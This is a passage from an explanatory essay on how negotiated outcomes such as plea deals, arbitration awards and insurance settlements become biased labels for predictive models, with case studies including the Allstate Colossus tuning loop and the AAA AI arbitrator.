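Bargaining produces an even larger share of labels in criminal records. Criminal Legal News reports in *Study's Data Show Racial Disparity in Plea Bargaining Outcomes* that more than 95% of American convictions come from guilty pleas.

Suppose the police book a man for felony assault after a bar fight. The prosecutor offers to drop that charge if he pleads guilty to disorderly conduct, and he accepts. His record now shows a conviction for disorderly conduct, whatever he did in the bar. The deal also limits his punishment, because the crime of conviction determines which sentences a judge can impose. Prosecutors therefore often have more power over sentences than judges do, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Research Finds Evidence of Racial Bias in Plea Deals*.

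Plea bargains also have a settlement range, but it is measured in charges and months in prison instead of dollars. *What Can Plea Bargaining Teach Us About Racial Bias in Criminal Justice?* (Jordan, 2020) models a prosecutor who wants to avoid the cost of a trial and a defendant who wants to avoid its risk. In this model, a defendant who is more likely to be convicted will accept a longer sentence to avoid a trial.

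Being in jail weakens a defendant's bargaining position. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) cites several studies which found that detention before trial leads people to plead guilty to charges that would not otherwise have ended in conviction. A man who will lose his job if he stays in jail until Friday may accept a bad plea deal on Wednesday. In a dataset, his conviction looks the same as one that followed a full trial.

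### Racial differences in plea terms

The legal scholar Carlos Berdejó examined seven years of records from Dane County, Wisconsin. The criminal justice news site WitnessLA reported that the records covered 48,368 cases, 17,561 of which included a felony charge. White defendants were 25% more likely than Black defendants to have their most serious charge dropped or reduced.

The gap was wider in the 30,807 misdemeanour cases. The Marshall Project's *When Race Tips the Scales in Plea Bargaining* (2017) reported that white defendants were over 74% more likely than Black defendants to have every charge that could have led to imprisonment dropped, dismissed or reduced (37% compared with 21%). There was little difference in severe felony cases. Berdejó suggests that prosecutors who know little about a defendant use race to predict whether that person will reoffend.

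The evidence against two defendants may differ even when their charges match, so a gap in outcomes doesn't by itself prove unequal treatment. Jordan studies this problem using 35 years of felony records from Chicago. He uses both the average sentence and the share of defendants who go to trial for each group, because one measure alone can't distinguish a weak case from a weak bargainer.

In Jordan's model, weak evidence leads to more trials and shorter sentences. A prosecutor who is biased against a group is more willing to take its members to trial, which leads to more trials and longer sentences. Black defendants in Chicago had more trials and shorter sentences than white defendants facing the same charges. Jordan concludes that they faced weaker cases, and his full statistical estimates also point to prosecutor bias. At initial review, prosecutors also rejected more of the charges that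 police brought against Black suspects.

These inferences depend on the model being right, but they support a quite different reading of the raw averages. A developer who saw only the shorter sentences might conclude that the courts had treated Black defendants leniently, when many of those defendants may have faced charges the evidence didn't support. If Dane County's police also brought weaker cases against Black suspects, which nobody has shown, the charge reductions there would understate the difference in treatment.

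A smaller study by Metcalfe and Chiricos covered 907 felony cases handled by public defenders in one Florida county. Criminal Legal News reported that Black defendants were less likely to plead guilty and could expect less in return if they did. Because the terms of a deal affect who accepts it, a dataset of guilty pleas can differ from the full set of prosecutions in both its labels and the people it contains.

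### Bargained inputs and bargained labels

A guilty plea can enter a model's data as an input, when a past conviction is used to help predict something else, or as the label, when the model is trained to predict the conviction itself. These two uses have different consequences.

Suppose a court wants to predict who will miss a hearing, which a clerk can record as fact. Of 100 people who once committed the same felony, 50 bargained the charge down to a misdemeanour and 50 didn't, and 30% of each group miss hearings. Another 50 people committed only a misdemeanour, and 10% of them miss hearings. A model given only the recorded conviction predicts 30% for everyone with a felony on file and 20% for everyone with a misdemeanour on file.

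People who bargained successfully look safer than they are, and people whose offences really were minor look riskier than they are. But the label is still sound, so better information about the original offences would reduce the model's errors on the test set. If the label were the crime of conviction, that information would help only to the extent that it predicted the deal, and the model would score best by learning which people get good deals.

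Lum and colleagues studied how booking charges can distort the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that recommends how closely to supervise people between arrest and trial. The tool scores the risk that someone will miss court or be arrested again, partly from past convictions, which may come from plea deals. It also uses the current booking charge, which the police choose with almost no oversight. An officer who finds one illegal gun could book the suspect for three. The district attorney should correct such a charge, but that takes about 48 hours, and the tool must make its recommendation within 24 so that low-risk people can go home.

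Some booking charges, such as robbery, automatically produce a recommendation against release, which is the strictest level. Others, such as arson, make the recommendation one level stricter. Lum and colleagues measured the effect of booking charges using 1,916 records of public defenders' clients from a San Francisco trial of the tool in 2016 and 2017. They reproduced the tool's rules in code, checked that the code matched the original results, and compared the recommendations with those that would have followed from conviction charges alone. Booking charges that never led to a conviction had made the recommendation stricter in about 27% of cases.

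One side sets the booking charge alone, but the convictions Lum and colleagues compared it with result largely from bargaining. A prosecutor may drop an accurate charge as part of a plea deal, and it would then be counted as unsubstantiated, making the 27% figure too high. A jailed defendant may also plead guilty to an inflated charge, which would make the figure too low. Lum and colleagues call conviction charges "an imperfect ground truth" and add that high booking charges can become the starting point for plea talks, so the officer's choice of charge may influence the conviction that later seems to confirm it.

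*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that pretrial risk datasets contain so many measurement errors and biases that they are poorly suited to benchmarking, and that testing fairness methods on them shows little about what would happen in a real court. Even the label "arrested again", which nobody negotiates, depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop.

### Giving both sides the forecast

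Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested what happens when both sides of a dispute see a prediction based on past settlements and judgments. They ran the experiment with Mexico City's labour court, where nearly all cases come from dismissed workers seeking severance pay. The court received over 35,000 cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000.

One obstacle to settlement was overconfidence. In the first phase, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while the firms' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%. These estimates add up to 147%, so they can't both be right. The researchers' model put the workers' chance at 41%.

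The researchers first fitted this model, called the calculator, to 2,158 concluded cases, and later to 5,005. It used details such as the worker's wage and years of service to predict how the case would end and how much the worker would collect. An assistant gave the parties a printed sheet and spent about five minutes explaining it. The first phase ran in one section of the court in 2016 and included cases at every stage. J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates* counts 1,097 cases in that phase, including a separate group sent to a conciliator. The second phase covered 1,838 cases at their first hearing. The researchers assigned the calculator at random, by case in the first phase and by day in the second.

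In the first phase, the calculator raised same-day settlements from 6% of cases to about 11%. In the second, it added 3.9 percentage points to a rate of 16%, but this increase was not quite statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

The gains came from hearings that the worker attended in person:

| Phase | Same-day settlement with worker present, no calculator | Increase with calculator |
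|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 15.5 points |
| Second | 27% | 14.1 points |

The calculator had almost no effect when only the worker's lawyer was there. Workers attended 18% of hearings, and those who came might have been readier to settle anyway, so Sadka and colleagues used the court's randomly assigned hearing times to correct for who attended. The pattern held. The difference persisted for three and a half years, which suggests that the lawyers never passed the information on.

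The lawyers' incentives may explain why. Private lawyers charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. With dozens of cases at once, they could risk a trial and wait years for the result, but an unemployed client often couldn't. The calculator increased settlements only among workers with private lawyers, though the group with public lawyers was much smaller. In a third phase, the researchers gave forecasts to dismissed workers before they had hired a lawyer or filed a case, and settlements rose by 6.4 percentage points from 39%. J-PAL reports that Mexico's 2019 labour reform drew on the experiment and requires workers to attend conciliation in person before they can sue.

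The extra settlements mostly replaced judgments from which the worker would have collected nothing. When the worker was present, outcomes for workers clearly improved on a measure that gives more weight to small payouts, but the average payout did not change significantly.

The calculator was trained on cases from a court where workers collected, on average, about half of the legal minimum. Many had been paid in cash and couldn't prove their wages, and some had been made to sign an undated resignation letter when they were hired. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts reproduce any bias in past decisions. They defend the forecasts on the grounds that the parties needed an accurate picture of what they faced, much as parents choosing a school need to know how good it is now.

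A worker who treated the forecast as a fair price might therefore accept an amount that reflected earlier workers' weakness. Few seem to have done so. Among cases that settled, 29% of those with the calculator ended within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% of those without it.

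## Arbitration awards as labels

An arbitrator is a private judge who decides a dispute in place of a court. The decision, called an award, normally binds both sides, and courts can rarely overturn it. Awards look like better labels than settlements because a neutral person has considered both sides' arguments and ruled. But the parties usually help choose that person, and many arbitrators earn money only when someone picks them.

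### How an arbitrator reaches an award

Many people agree to arbitration before any dispute arises. Virtually every American brokerage firm has customers sign a contract that sends any dispute to arbitration instead of court (Egan, Matvos and Seru, *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, 2025). In other cases the law requires arbitration, as New Jersey's did for unresolved pay disputes between towns and their police unions.

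An administrator often gives the two sides a list of candidates for arbitrator. Each side strikes out some names and ranks the rest, and the candidate with the best combined rank gets the job.

The rules also limit what the arbitrator may decide. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any figure. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. Suppose a police union asks for an 8% raise, the town offers 4%, and the arbitrator thinks 6.5% is fair. A conventional arbitrator can award 6.5%, but a final-offer arbitrator who picks the closer offer awards 8%. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman found that practising arbitrators do choose the closer offer. The rule is meant to encourage moderate offers, because an extreme one will probably lose.

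A final-offer label is therefore always one side's offer. The 8% shows only that the arbitrator preferred a figure above 6%. The share of cases each side wins doesn't reveal bias either. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) found that New Jersey's police unions won a high proportion of final-offer cases before impartial arbitrators. Impartial arbitrators side with unions more often if the unions make more moderate offers. If the union in the example had asked for 10%, the town would have won.

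### Whether arbitrators split the difference

Critics of conventional arbitration suspect that arbitrators simply choose the midpoint of the two offers. That takes less work than weighing the evidence, and it may make an arbitrator look fair enough to hire again. Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, expresses the idea as a weighted average:

award = w × (figure the facts support) + (1 − w) × (midpoint of the offers)

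If w is 1, the offers have no influence. If w is 0.5 in the police example, the award is 6.25%, halfway between 6.5% and the midpoint of 6%. If the union had demanded 12% instead of 8%, the award would be 7.25% on the same facts. By the power test, the extra percentage point comes from the parties, because it goes to whichever side makes the bolder offer.

Awards near the midpoint don't prove that arbitrators split the difference between the two offers. Bloom credits Farber with a rival explanation from 1981, that the parties set their offers around the award they expect. If both sides know that arbitrators have been awarding about 6%, the town may offer 4% and the union may ask for 8%. An arbitrator who ignored both offers and awarded the usual 6% would still land in the middle.

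Some awards are settlements that the parties reached themselves. Morris Horowitz, an economist and arbitrator who commented on Bloom's study, describes parties who privately agree on terms that their own members or voters would dislike. They arrange their "final" positions around those terms and have the arbitrator sign the result, so that each side can blame the arbitrator. A dataset would record the settlement as the arbitrator's decision.

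To test whether arbitrators split the difference, Ashenfelter and Bloom compared New Jersey's conventional awards with final-offer decisions from the same set of arbitrators. They concluded that the arbitrators applied the same standards under both systems, which is evidence against mechanical compromise. Bloom later called this a fairly weak test, partly because simpler and richer versions produced different results.

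In *Arbitrator Decision Making*, Bazerman and Farber invented 25 cases and set the offers themselves, so that the parties had no influence on the offers. Awards depended on both the facts and the offers, and arbitrators gave the facts more weight when the offers were far apart. Parties could therefore influence an award through their offers, but only to a limited extent. Bloom objected that the offers bore no relation to the facts, which made some cases look like misprints. In about 13% of the decisions, arbitrators went above the union's demand or below the employer's offer, which rarely happens in practice.

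For his own experiment, Bloom adapted four real police disputes and sent different arbitrators the same file with different offers. In the file from North Bergen, the town offered no raise. When the union demanded 9%, six arbitrators awarded an average of 4.3%. When it demanded 14%, three others awarded an average of 7.0%. Across all 55 decisions, raising the midpoint between the two sides' offers by one percentage point raised the award by about 0.88 points, and the differences between the four files had no clear further effect.

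Only eight of the awards fell exactly on the midpoint. Bloom thinks the arbitrators did consider the facts, but weighed them so differently from one another that the effect looked like random noise. The experiment was also small, and the arbitrators were unpaid. Bloom mailed out 527 exercises to get those 55 decisions. Horowitz admitted that he gave such surveys less thought when he was busy, so paid arbitrators may follow the offers less closely.

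Almost all the arbitrators justified their awards by the facts of the case, even though the awards varied with the parties' offers. A model trained on written awards could learn to reproduce these explanations without learning how the offers influenced the awards. Conventional awards often omit the final offers, so a developer may be unable to check for that influence.

### How brokerage firms get friendlier arbitrators

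Egan and colleagues studied 4,699 disputes between American consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. In a typical case, a customer accuses an adviser of misrepresenting an investment or trading excessively to earn commissions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, runs the arbitrations. For most of the period, it drew ten candidates at random for each panel seat. From 2007, each side could strike up to four of them.

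The researchers first measured how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who heard similar cases in the same place at the same time. They adjusted for the allegations, the financial product, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation less generous awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed. On the median claim of $240,000, that is $33,600 less.

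Adding the arbitrator's identity to the statistical model raised the share of variation in awards it explained from 19% to 55%. That increase overstates how much arbitrators matter, because many heard only a few cases. When the researchers shuffled the arbitrators among the cases at random, the model still explained 37%. The 14-point estimate corrects for this kind of noise.

The random lists let the researchers see who was chosen from the same set of candidates. If firms and consumers knew the candidates equally well, firms would strike the generous ones, consumers would strike the harsh ones, and neither type would have an advantage. In the 536 cases for which the researchers had lists, among arbitrators with at least five awards on record, those who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the job than those who gave above-average awards. Among everyone on the lists,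 the relationship was less than half as strong, perhaps because a few awards are a poor guide to an arbitrator's leanings.

Firms may face many claims and can keep private lists of arbitrators to strike, whereas a customer typically arbitrates once. Compared with customers who represented themselves, those who hired lawyers specialising in securities arbitration got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher. Hiring any other lawyer made no clear difference. The firms' advantage also fell by more than half after FINRA limited strikes in 2007. That is hard to explain if harsher arbitrators were simply getting weaker cases.

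### Why the whole pool tilts

Suppose a list has ten names and each side strikes four. A well-informed firm strikes the four most generous arbitrators, and a customer who knows nothing about them strikes four at random. Each of the six least generous arbitrators then has a one-in-six chance of getting the job. If the customer were equally well informed, only the two in the middle would remain on the list.

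An arbitrator who believes customers deserve 70% of their claims but keeps getting struck could start awarding 65%. But other arbitrators have the same incentive, and a firm strikes whoever is most generous compared with the rest. If arbitrators cared only about fees, they would keep undercutting one another until everyone gave the lowest possible award.

Egan and colleagues assume that arbitrators also care about fairness. In their model, each arbitrator chooses a level of generosity to maximise

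chance of selection × (fee − θ × |award given − award believed fair|)

The number θ measures how much an arbitrator dislikes departing from a fair award. The researchers set it so that the model would reproduce the roughly five-point rise in awards that followed the 2007 limit on strikes. At that value, an arbitrator would lower an award by one percentage point of the claim in return for an extra $100 of income.

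A customer who hires a specialist can avoid the arbitrators on the list who are harshest on customers, but all ten arbitrators may already have lowered their awards to stay acceptable to firms. One informed customer is not enough to change that incentive. If all customers were informed, harsh arbitrators would lose work too, and awards would no longer tilt toward firms. Each customer who becomes informed therefore helps the others slightly.

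On average, customers received 53% of the amount they claimed. In the model, they would receive an estimated 61% if neither side had any say in who heard the case. With an average claim of about $750,000, the difference is roughly $60,000. Firms' better use of strikes accounts for about 4.5 of the 8 percentage points, and competition among arbitrators accounts for the other 3.5. Most of the gain would go to customers with large awards relative to their claims. The 90th percentile award would rise from 73% to 89% of the claim, while the 10th percentile award would rise only from 32% to 33%.

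The same incentives can make raising arbitrators' pay backfire, though regulators have considered it as a way to encourage fair decisions. In the model, doubling the fee lowers the average award by another 6 points, because each appointment becomes more valuable and firms have more influence over who gets it.

The 61% depends on the assumption that firms can see every arbitrator's leanings and customers can see none. It also reflects what arbitrators think is fair, which may differ from what the claims are worth. The evidence that firms get friendlier arbitrators is stronger than the estimate of how far the whole pool has shifted, because comparing arbitrators with one another can't detect a shift they all share.

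A model trained on the awards could treat similar cases more consistently than individual arbitrators did, because it would average over many arbitrators. That would be an improvement, but its average prediction would still be 53%. Identifying the arbitrator in each case would help the model separate harsh arbitrators from generous ones, but the training data would still contain no awards from a pool that hadn't shifted.

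### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It initially handled two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents alone. The AAA and its international division announced that they had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The system also uses a library of legal prompts. It is unclear from the announcement how much the awards changed the underlying model and how much they shaped its instructions.

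Both parties have to consent to using the AI arbitrator, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. They submit their arguments and evidence, then check the AI's summaries for mistakes. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits and issues. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator* web page, the parties see the final award but not the AI's draft or its analysis of the issues.

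AAA has since extended the service to commercial disputes, still limited to two-party cases decided on documents only. It advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster, but describes its results as early. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that it was not yet clear whether the system would be widely used.

AAA stresses that a human always decides the case. Didia (2026), AAA's technology chief, describes the AI in the presentation *Practical Exposure to AI* as performing the legal reasoning and drafting the decision, which a human reviews. The protection this review provides depends on how often arbitrators change the draft. A reviewer may catch a misread contract but miss a general tendency to award too little, especially if the reviewer's own past awards had it too. AAA-ICDR also said it would benchmark the drafts against expert human judgment, but that comparison could miss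 the tendency if the experts share it.

### What the securities evidence implies for construction

The findings about brokerage customers come from disputes in which one side knew the arbitrators much better than the other, so they don't show that AAA's system is biased. If a developer and a large contractor both arbitrate regularly, each can strike the candidates who favour its opponent. Egan and colleagues' model predicts that competition then pushes arbitrators towards the middle, so awards from such disputes could be better labels than the securities awards.

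Some of AAA's users are less evenly matched. AAA's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and people representing themselves account for nearly 40% of AAA's commercial and construction cases. A small subcontractor might know as little about the candidates as a brokerage customer does. To find out whether this lack of knowledge affected the training awards, researchers would need the awards, the facts of each case and the lists of candidates the parties chose from. AAA's training data aren't public, so outsiders can't check.

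The AI arbitrator could also change how parties use their influence. Unlike a human arbitrator, the software doesn't compete for fees from one case to the next, but either party can refuse to use it, much as they might strike a human arbitrator from a list. AAA also offers a simulator that predicts an outcome from one side's submission. A company with many disputes could learn which kinds of case the system tends to decide in its favour and consent only to those. An opponent with a single dispute would have far less chance to learn this. Nobody has shown that companies choose cases this way.

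## Insurance claims software tuned on past settlements

After a car accident, an injured person usually negotiates with an adjuster, an insurance company employee who values claims and makes offers. The insurer records what it paid and can use a model trained on old settlements to calculate new offers. If those offers influence what people accept, the model helps produce its own future labels. This creates a feedback loop in which an offer that is too low can lead to a low settlement, which goes into the data and lowers the next offer.

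The best-documented example is Colossus, a program that Allstate, a large American car insurer, introduced in 1995 and 1996. State regulators investigated Allstate's use of it and reached an agreement with the company in 2010. The agreement, part of the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), describes how settlements feed back into the software.

### From an injury to an offer

Colossus estimates general damages, which compensate people for pain, suffering and other non-financial harm. Such harm has no market price, so past settlements are an obvious guide. The adjuster enters special damages, such as medical bills and lost wages, and the program adds them to its estimate.

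Suppose a woman has whiplash. The adjuster enters her diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, using a set of about 600 injury profiles. Roughly 10,000 rules turn this information into "trauma severity points", which run from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most serious injuries. A curve then converts the points into dollars, and the program recommends a range. If the adjuster thinks she was 10% to blame for the accident, the program takes 10% off.

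People wrote the rules in Colossus, so only the curve comes from settlement data. This makes Colossus much simpler than a modern machine learning model, but the curve has the same weakness as any model fitted to compromise labels.

At Allstate, a second employee, called an Evaluation Consultant, reviewed the file with the adjuster and set an "Evaluation Range" for the negotiation. The adjuster stayed within that range unless new information or other circumstances changed the claim's value. Regulators found that Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and settled more than 90% of those within the Evaluation Range.

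The 90% figure could be high because the consultants were good at predicting what claimants would accept, or because their ranges determined what claimants could get. It also doesn't show how closely payments followed the software, because the consultant's range could differ from the one Colossus recommended. The regulators found no evidence of a rule that made employees settle near the Colossus figure.

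### How Allstate refitted the curve

Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate compared recent settlements with the program's recommendations and decided whether to move the curve. It called this tuning, and it did it separately in 119 regions. The main measure was the payment rate:

payment rate = total dollars paid / total dollars recommended

If Allstate paid $950,000 on claims for which Colossus had recommended $1 million, the payment rate was 0.95. The agreement set a target as close to 1.00 as possible, with no more than half of the claims settling above the recommendation. Allstate would generally move the curve if the rate fell below 0.98 or rose above 1.02.

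Some settlements never entered this calculation. The agreement excluded claims in which

- Allstate paid nothing
- the payment was no larger than the special damages
- the claimant was partly at fault, or there was a contribution to the payment
- scarring accounted for $5,000 or more, or for at least half of the recommended general damages
- the payment reached or exceeded the policy limit.

There are sensible reasons for these rules. If someone has an $80,000 injury but the driver's policy covers only $25,000, a payment of $25,000 is a poor guide to what the injury is worth. Some of the exclusions also work against the insurer. For example, leaving out claims that paid nothing raises the payment rate.

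Allstate then removed extreme outliers automatically. Staff reviewed any remaining claim that had settled for at least 50% more or 50% less than the top of the Colossus range. They could remove a claim only if something outside the software's inputs had significantly influenced the payment. Head office would recheck at least 10% of the claims they removed.

A hypothetical example shows how much this review can matter. Colossus recommends $10,000 for each of five claims, and they settle for $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $22,000. The payment rate is 60,000/50,000 = 1.20, so the curve should go up. If a reviewer removes the $22,000 claim, the rate falls to 38,000/40,000 = 0.95, and the curve goes down.

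Removing the claim might be right if the driver was drunk and the insurer paid more because it feared an angry jury, since the extra money would have little to do with the injury. But the claimant may instead have got more by having a good lawyer and being able to afford to wait. Colossus has no input for that either, so the same rule could justify removing the claim, and the curve would then reflect only people with less bargaining power.

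A reviewer could equally remove the claim of someone who accepted $4,000 to pay the rent, although claim files probably seldom record such reasons. Cut-offs that remove large differences in both directions will also tend to remove more dollars above the recommendation than below it, because a payment can exceed the recommendation by any amount but can't fall more than 100% below it.

### When a recommendation becomes the next label

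A second illustration, also not a finding about Allstate, follows the loop over several rounds. Let R be the recommendation and M the amount claimants would obtain if the software didn't exist. M is not the merit of the claim, since it already includes the claimants' bargaining weights. The settlement S is

S = k(1 − d)R + (1 − k)M

Here k is how strongly the recommendation influences the settlement, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (determines it fully), and d is the discount below the recommendation that adjusters aim for.

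There is reason to think d could be above zero. *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, explains that the payment rate uses the top of the Colossus range, and that the bottom is usually 20% lower. An adjuster who settles in the middle of the range therefore usually pays 10% less than the figure used for tuning.

Take a smaller discount of d = 0.05, with k = 0.9, and let R and M both start at $10,000. The first settlements come to

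0.9 × 0.95 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = $9,550

The insurer resets R to $9,550, and the next settlements come to about $9,165. After ten rounds R is about $7,545. It keeps falling until the settlement equals the recommendation, which happens at

R = (1 − k)M / (1 − k(1 − d)) = 0.1M / 0.145 = 0.69M

A 5% discount has grown into a 31% reduction because each round treats the discounted amount as the new full value. If d = 0, the formula gives R = M. Recommendations that start too low then recover slowly, since each round closes only a tenth of the gap.

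When R has fallen to 0.69M, the payment rate is exactly 1.00, so the insurer has met its target while paying claimants 31% less than they would otherwise have received. The payment rate doesn't reflect this reduction because it compares the software with settlements that the software influenced.

Allstate's tolerance band would stop the fall earlier. In the example, the payment rate climbs to 0.98 after seven rounds, when R is about 0.79M, and Allstate would generally leave the curve unchanged after that. But the band can also preserve an old cut. If R starts at 0.80M and adjusters take no discount, two rounds of tuning raise it to 0.84M. The payment rate is then below 1.02, so the recovery stops.

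The Consumer Federation of America (2014) made a similar complaint in a letter to regulators, arguing that "tuning is cumulative" and that only reinstalling the program with new starting values would remove the effects of earlier tuning. This follows from the equation if the insurer ignores small differences or adjusters keep taking a discount. Otherwise, the effects of old tuning fade. The agreement included one check, a requirement that Allstate review how staff valued claims in any region where it hadn't moved the curve for two tuning periods in a row.

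The size of the problem depends heavily on k. At k = 0.5, the same 5% discount lowers R only to 0.95M. An insurer could estimate k by hiding the recommendation from adjusters in a random sample of claims and comparing those settlements with the rest. The regulators' findings on Allstate include no such test, so the strength of the loop is unknown.

Adjusters can also push payments up by overstating injuries. Romano and Hunter quote a paper by the Insurance Services Office, which sold a rival program, as saying that Colossus initially cut payments by about 20%, but that the savings shrank to between 1% and 7% at most companies as adjusters learned which answers produced the figure they needed. The Insurance Services Office was advertising its own ability to catch this practice, so the numbers may be exaggerated. But if adjusters did this, the insurer's records would contain overstated injuries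 alongside payments that looked about right for those injuries.

### The dispute over underpayment

Mark Romano had been Allstate's top Colossus expert, responsible for tuning the program. He and Hunter allege that insurers could use it to underpay people, for example by lowering the whole curve by a fixed percentage or by removing large settlements and jury verdicts from the tuning data.

The insurer could also change the inputs instead of the curve. In one of their examples, a radiologist and a specialist both diagnose a herniated disc. The insurer has trained its adjuster to check whether the disc is compressing the spine. If the report doesn't mention compression, the adjuster may enter a less serious soft-tissue injury, and Colossus then recommends much less money.

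Some of Romano and Hunter's evidence comes from documents in a class action against several insurers and Computer Sciences Corporation, the company that sold Colossus. One of Computer Sciences' directors testified that customers' savings had at one time averaged about 19% or 20%. According to an Allstate document, the insurer had tuned Colossus to about 20% less than its claims offices had been paying on average. Romano and Hunter report that the class received more than $400 million, but that was a settlement too, so it doesn't establish how much Allstate or anyone else had underpaid.

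These documents are good evidence that insurers bought the program to reduce payments. By the power test, a 20% cut for the same injuries comes from the insurer, not the cases. It is harder to say whether the cut made payments less accurate. Allstate began reorganising its claims work because its injury payments were rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the rest of the industry's payments. If its adjusters had been overpaying, lower offers could have been closer to what the injuries were worth.

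The regulators reached a more favourable conclusion than Romano and Hunter did. Their examiners reviewed more than a million pages, obtained data on nearly two million claims and interviewed over 40 current and former employees. They "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", and they found no evidence of impropriety in any particular choice of tuning data, but they concluded that Allstate's managers needed to supervise tuning more closely.

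Steven Nachman, a senior New York regulator, was more critical in interviews. He told CLM, a claims industry group, that regional managers had too much freedom in tuning the program and that some had left out important data such as jury verdicts. He also told Hemenway, a trade journalist, that Allstate's use of the program did not always reflect recent settlements. Such errors could lower some offers and raise others, so they are compatible with a finding of no systematic underpayment.

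However, the regulators never reviewed individual claim files. They had planned to do so in a third phase if necessary, but decided it wasn't. Comparing the medical records with what adjusters entered would have been the most direct way to test the allegation about herniated discs. Romano also says the examiners never interviewed him.

The agreement also didn't explain what the regulators had compared Allstate's payments with. Comparing them with Colossus recommendations would reveal little, for the same reason that the payment rate can't reveal underpayment. To find out whether claimants were underpaid, someone would have needed to value a sample of injuries independently of Allstate's past settlements. The regulators' conclusion is evidence against a deliberate company-wide scheme that would leave traces in documents, but it can't rule out a curve that was too low everywhere.

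The Consumer Federation of America's *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims* argued that the new tuning rules were clearly meant to fix problems that the regulators said they hadn't found. The rules might also have been ordinary precautions. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing and paid $10 million for states to train examiners to monitor claims software.

### How a lawyer changes the payment

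In the feedback equation, M limits how far the software can lower settlements. A claimant who can credibly threaten to sue has a higher M, and having a lawyer is the easiest sign of this to find in a claims database.

The Insurance Research Council's *Auto Injury Insurance Claims* (2026) covers 7.4 million claims that nine American insurers paid between mid-2017 and mid-2022. By 2022, 57% of people claiming for bodily injury against another driver's insurance had a lawyer. Those with lawyers received $1.40 for every dollar of medical expenses after an estimated one-third legal fee, compared with $1.80 for those without, and they waited more than twice as long.

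Adding the lawyer's fee back gives $1.40/(2/3) = $2.10, so insurers paid more per dollar of medical bills when the claimant had a lawyer than the $1.80 they paid when there was none. A claims model would have the larger payment, before the fee, as its label. The lower ratio after fees does not show that lawyers cost people money, because it does not account for the size of the claims. At these rates, someone with $5,000 in medical bills and no lawyer would receive $9,000, while someone with $10,000 in bills would keep $14,000 after paying a lawyer.

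Lawyers may affect the medical bills too. Claims Journal (2014) reported on an earlier study by the same council, which found that people with lawyers were much more likely to have an MRI scan or go to a pain clinic for similar injuries. Colossus takes tests and treatment into account, so a lawyer could raise its recommendation before negotiations begin. The lawyers may have made sure that real injuries got proper attention, or some of the treatment may have been meant to inflate the claim. The council also found more apparent abuse among claims with lawyers. A model that has only the treatment records can't distinguish between the two explanations.

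The 2026 comparison also has a selection problem. People with serious injuries have more reason to hire a lawyer, and lawyers prefer cases that will pay well. The comparison doesn't correct for this, and it includes only claims that resulted in a payment, so it leaves out anyone who hired a lawyer and got nothing.

*Unresolved Conflict in Workers' Compensation* (Savych and Neumark, 2024) tried to separate the effect of lawyers from the differences between cases, using more than 950,000 workplace injury claims in 31 American states. Workers with lawyers received about $33,000 more on average. The difference was still $30,500 after adjustment for the type of injury, wages, age and many other details. However, the records didn't fully capture how badly workers were hurt.

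The researchers therefore looked for things that made workers more likely to hire a lawyer without otherwise changing what they were owed. One was how often other workers in the same area used lawyers for fairly simple injuries, such as cuts and fractures. Another was a late first payment. Half of the workers who waited more than 30 days for their first payment had a lawyer, compared with 29% of the others.

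Using only these sources of variation, Savych and Neumark estimated that lawyers raised payments by $7,700 to $12,400. Most of the original $33,000 gap therefore came from differences between the cases. The estimates depend on the assumption that a late payment doesn't itself signal a weaker or more complicated claim. Nobody can test that directly, but the results changed little when the researchers compared claims handled by the same insurer or employer.

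The dollar amounts may not apply to car accidents, because workers' compensation follows legal formulas and mainly covers lost income. Savych and Neumark also can't say which payments were right, since insurers may underpay workers who have no lawyer, or lawyers may obtain more than their clients are entitled to.

Some models leave out whether a claimant has a lawyer, so their predictions average over the effect of having one. The same happens with any other missing measure of bargaining power. *A new strategy for finite-sample valid prediction of future insurance claims* (2026) tests a forecasting method on an older set of car injury claims and leaves out legal representation because most people decide whether to hire a lawyer after the accident.

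### Claims models in 2025 and 2026

Insurers publish little about which settlements they use to train their current models, but academic work gives some idea of what such a model can learn. *Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (2026) fits a model to cases that settled for a positive payment. The median settlement rises sharply with the number of lawyers and expert witnesses on the plaintiff's side, and more moderately with the number on the defendant's side. It also varies with the plaintiff's demographic characteristics and with the state.

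Bigger cases attract more lawyers and experts, so these patterns don't show how much each lawyer or expert adds to a settlement. But an insurer that used a model trained on past settlements to set offers, and not just to forecast its costs, would offer less to people who couldn't afford experts.

Newer systems have better evidence about the accident itself. According to *A $1,200 claim took eight months* (Green, 2026), claims software can now use photographs of a damaged car to estimate the force of the impact and the likelihood of injury. Developers could check the force estimate against crash tests, which would make it much closer to a measurement. The accuracy of the injury estimate depends on its labels, and if those come from paid claims, the estimate will still reflect bargaining.

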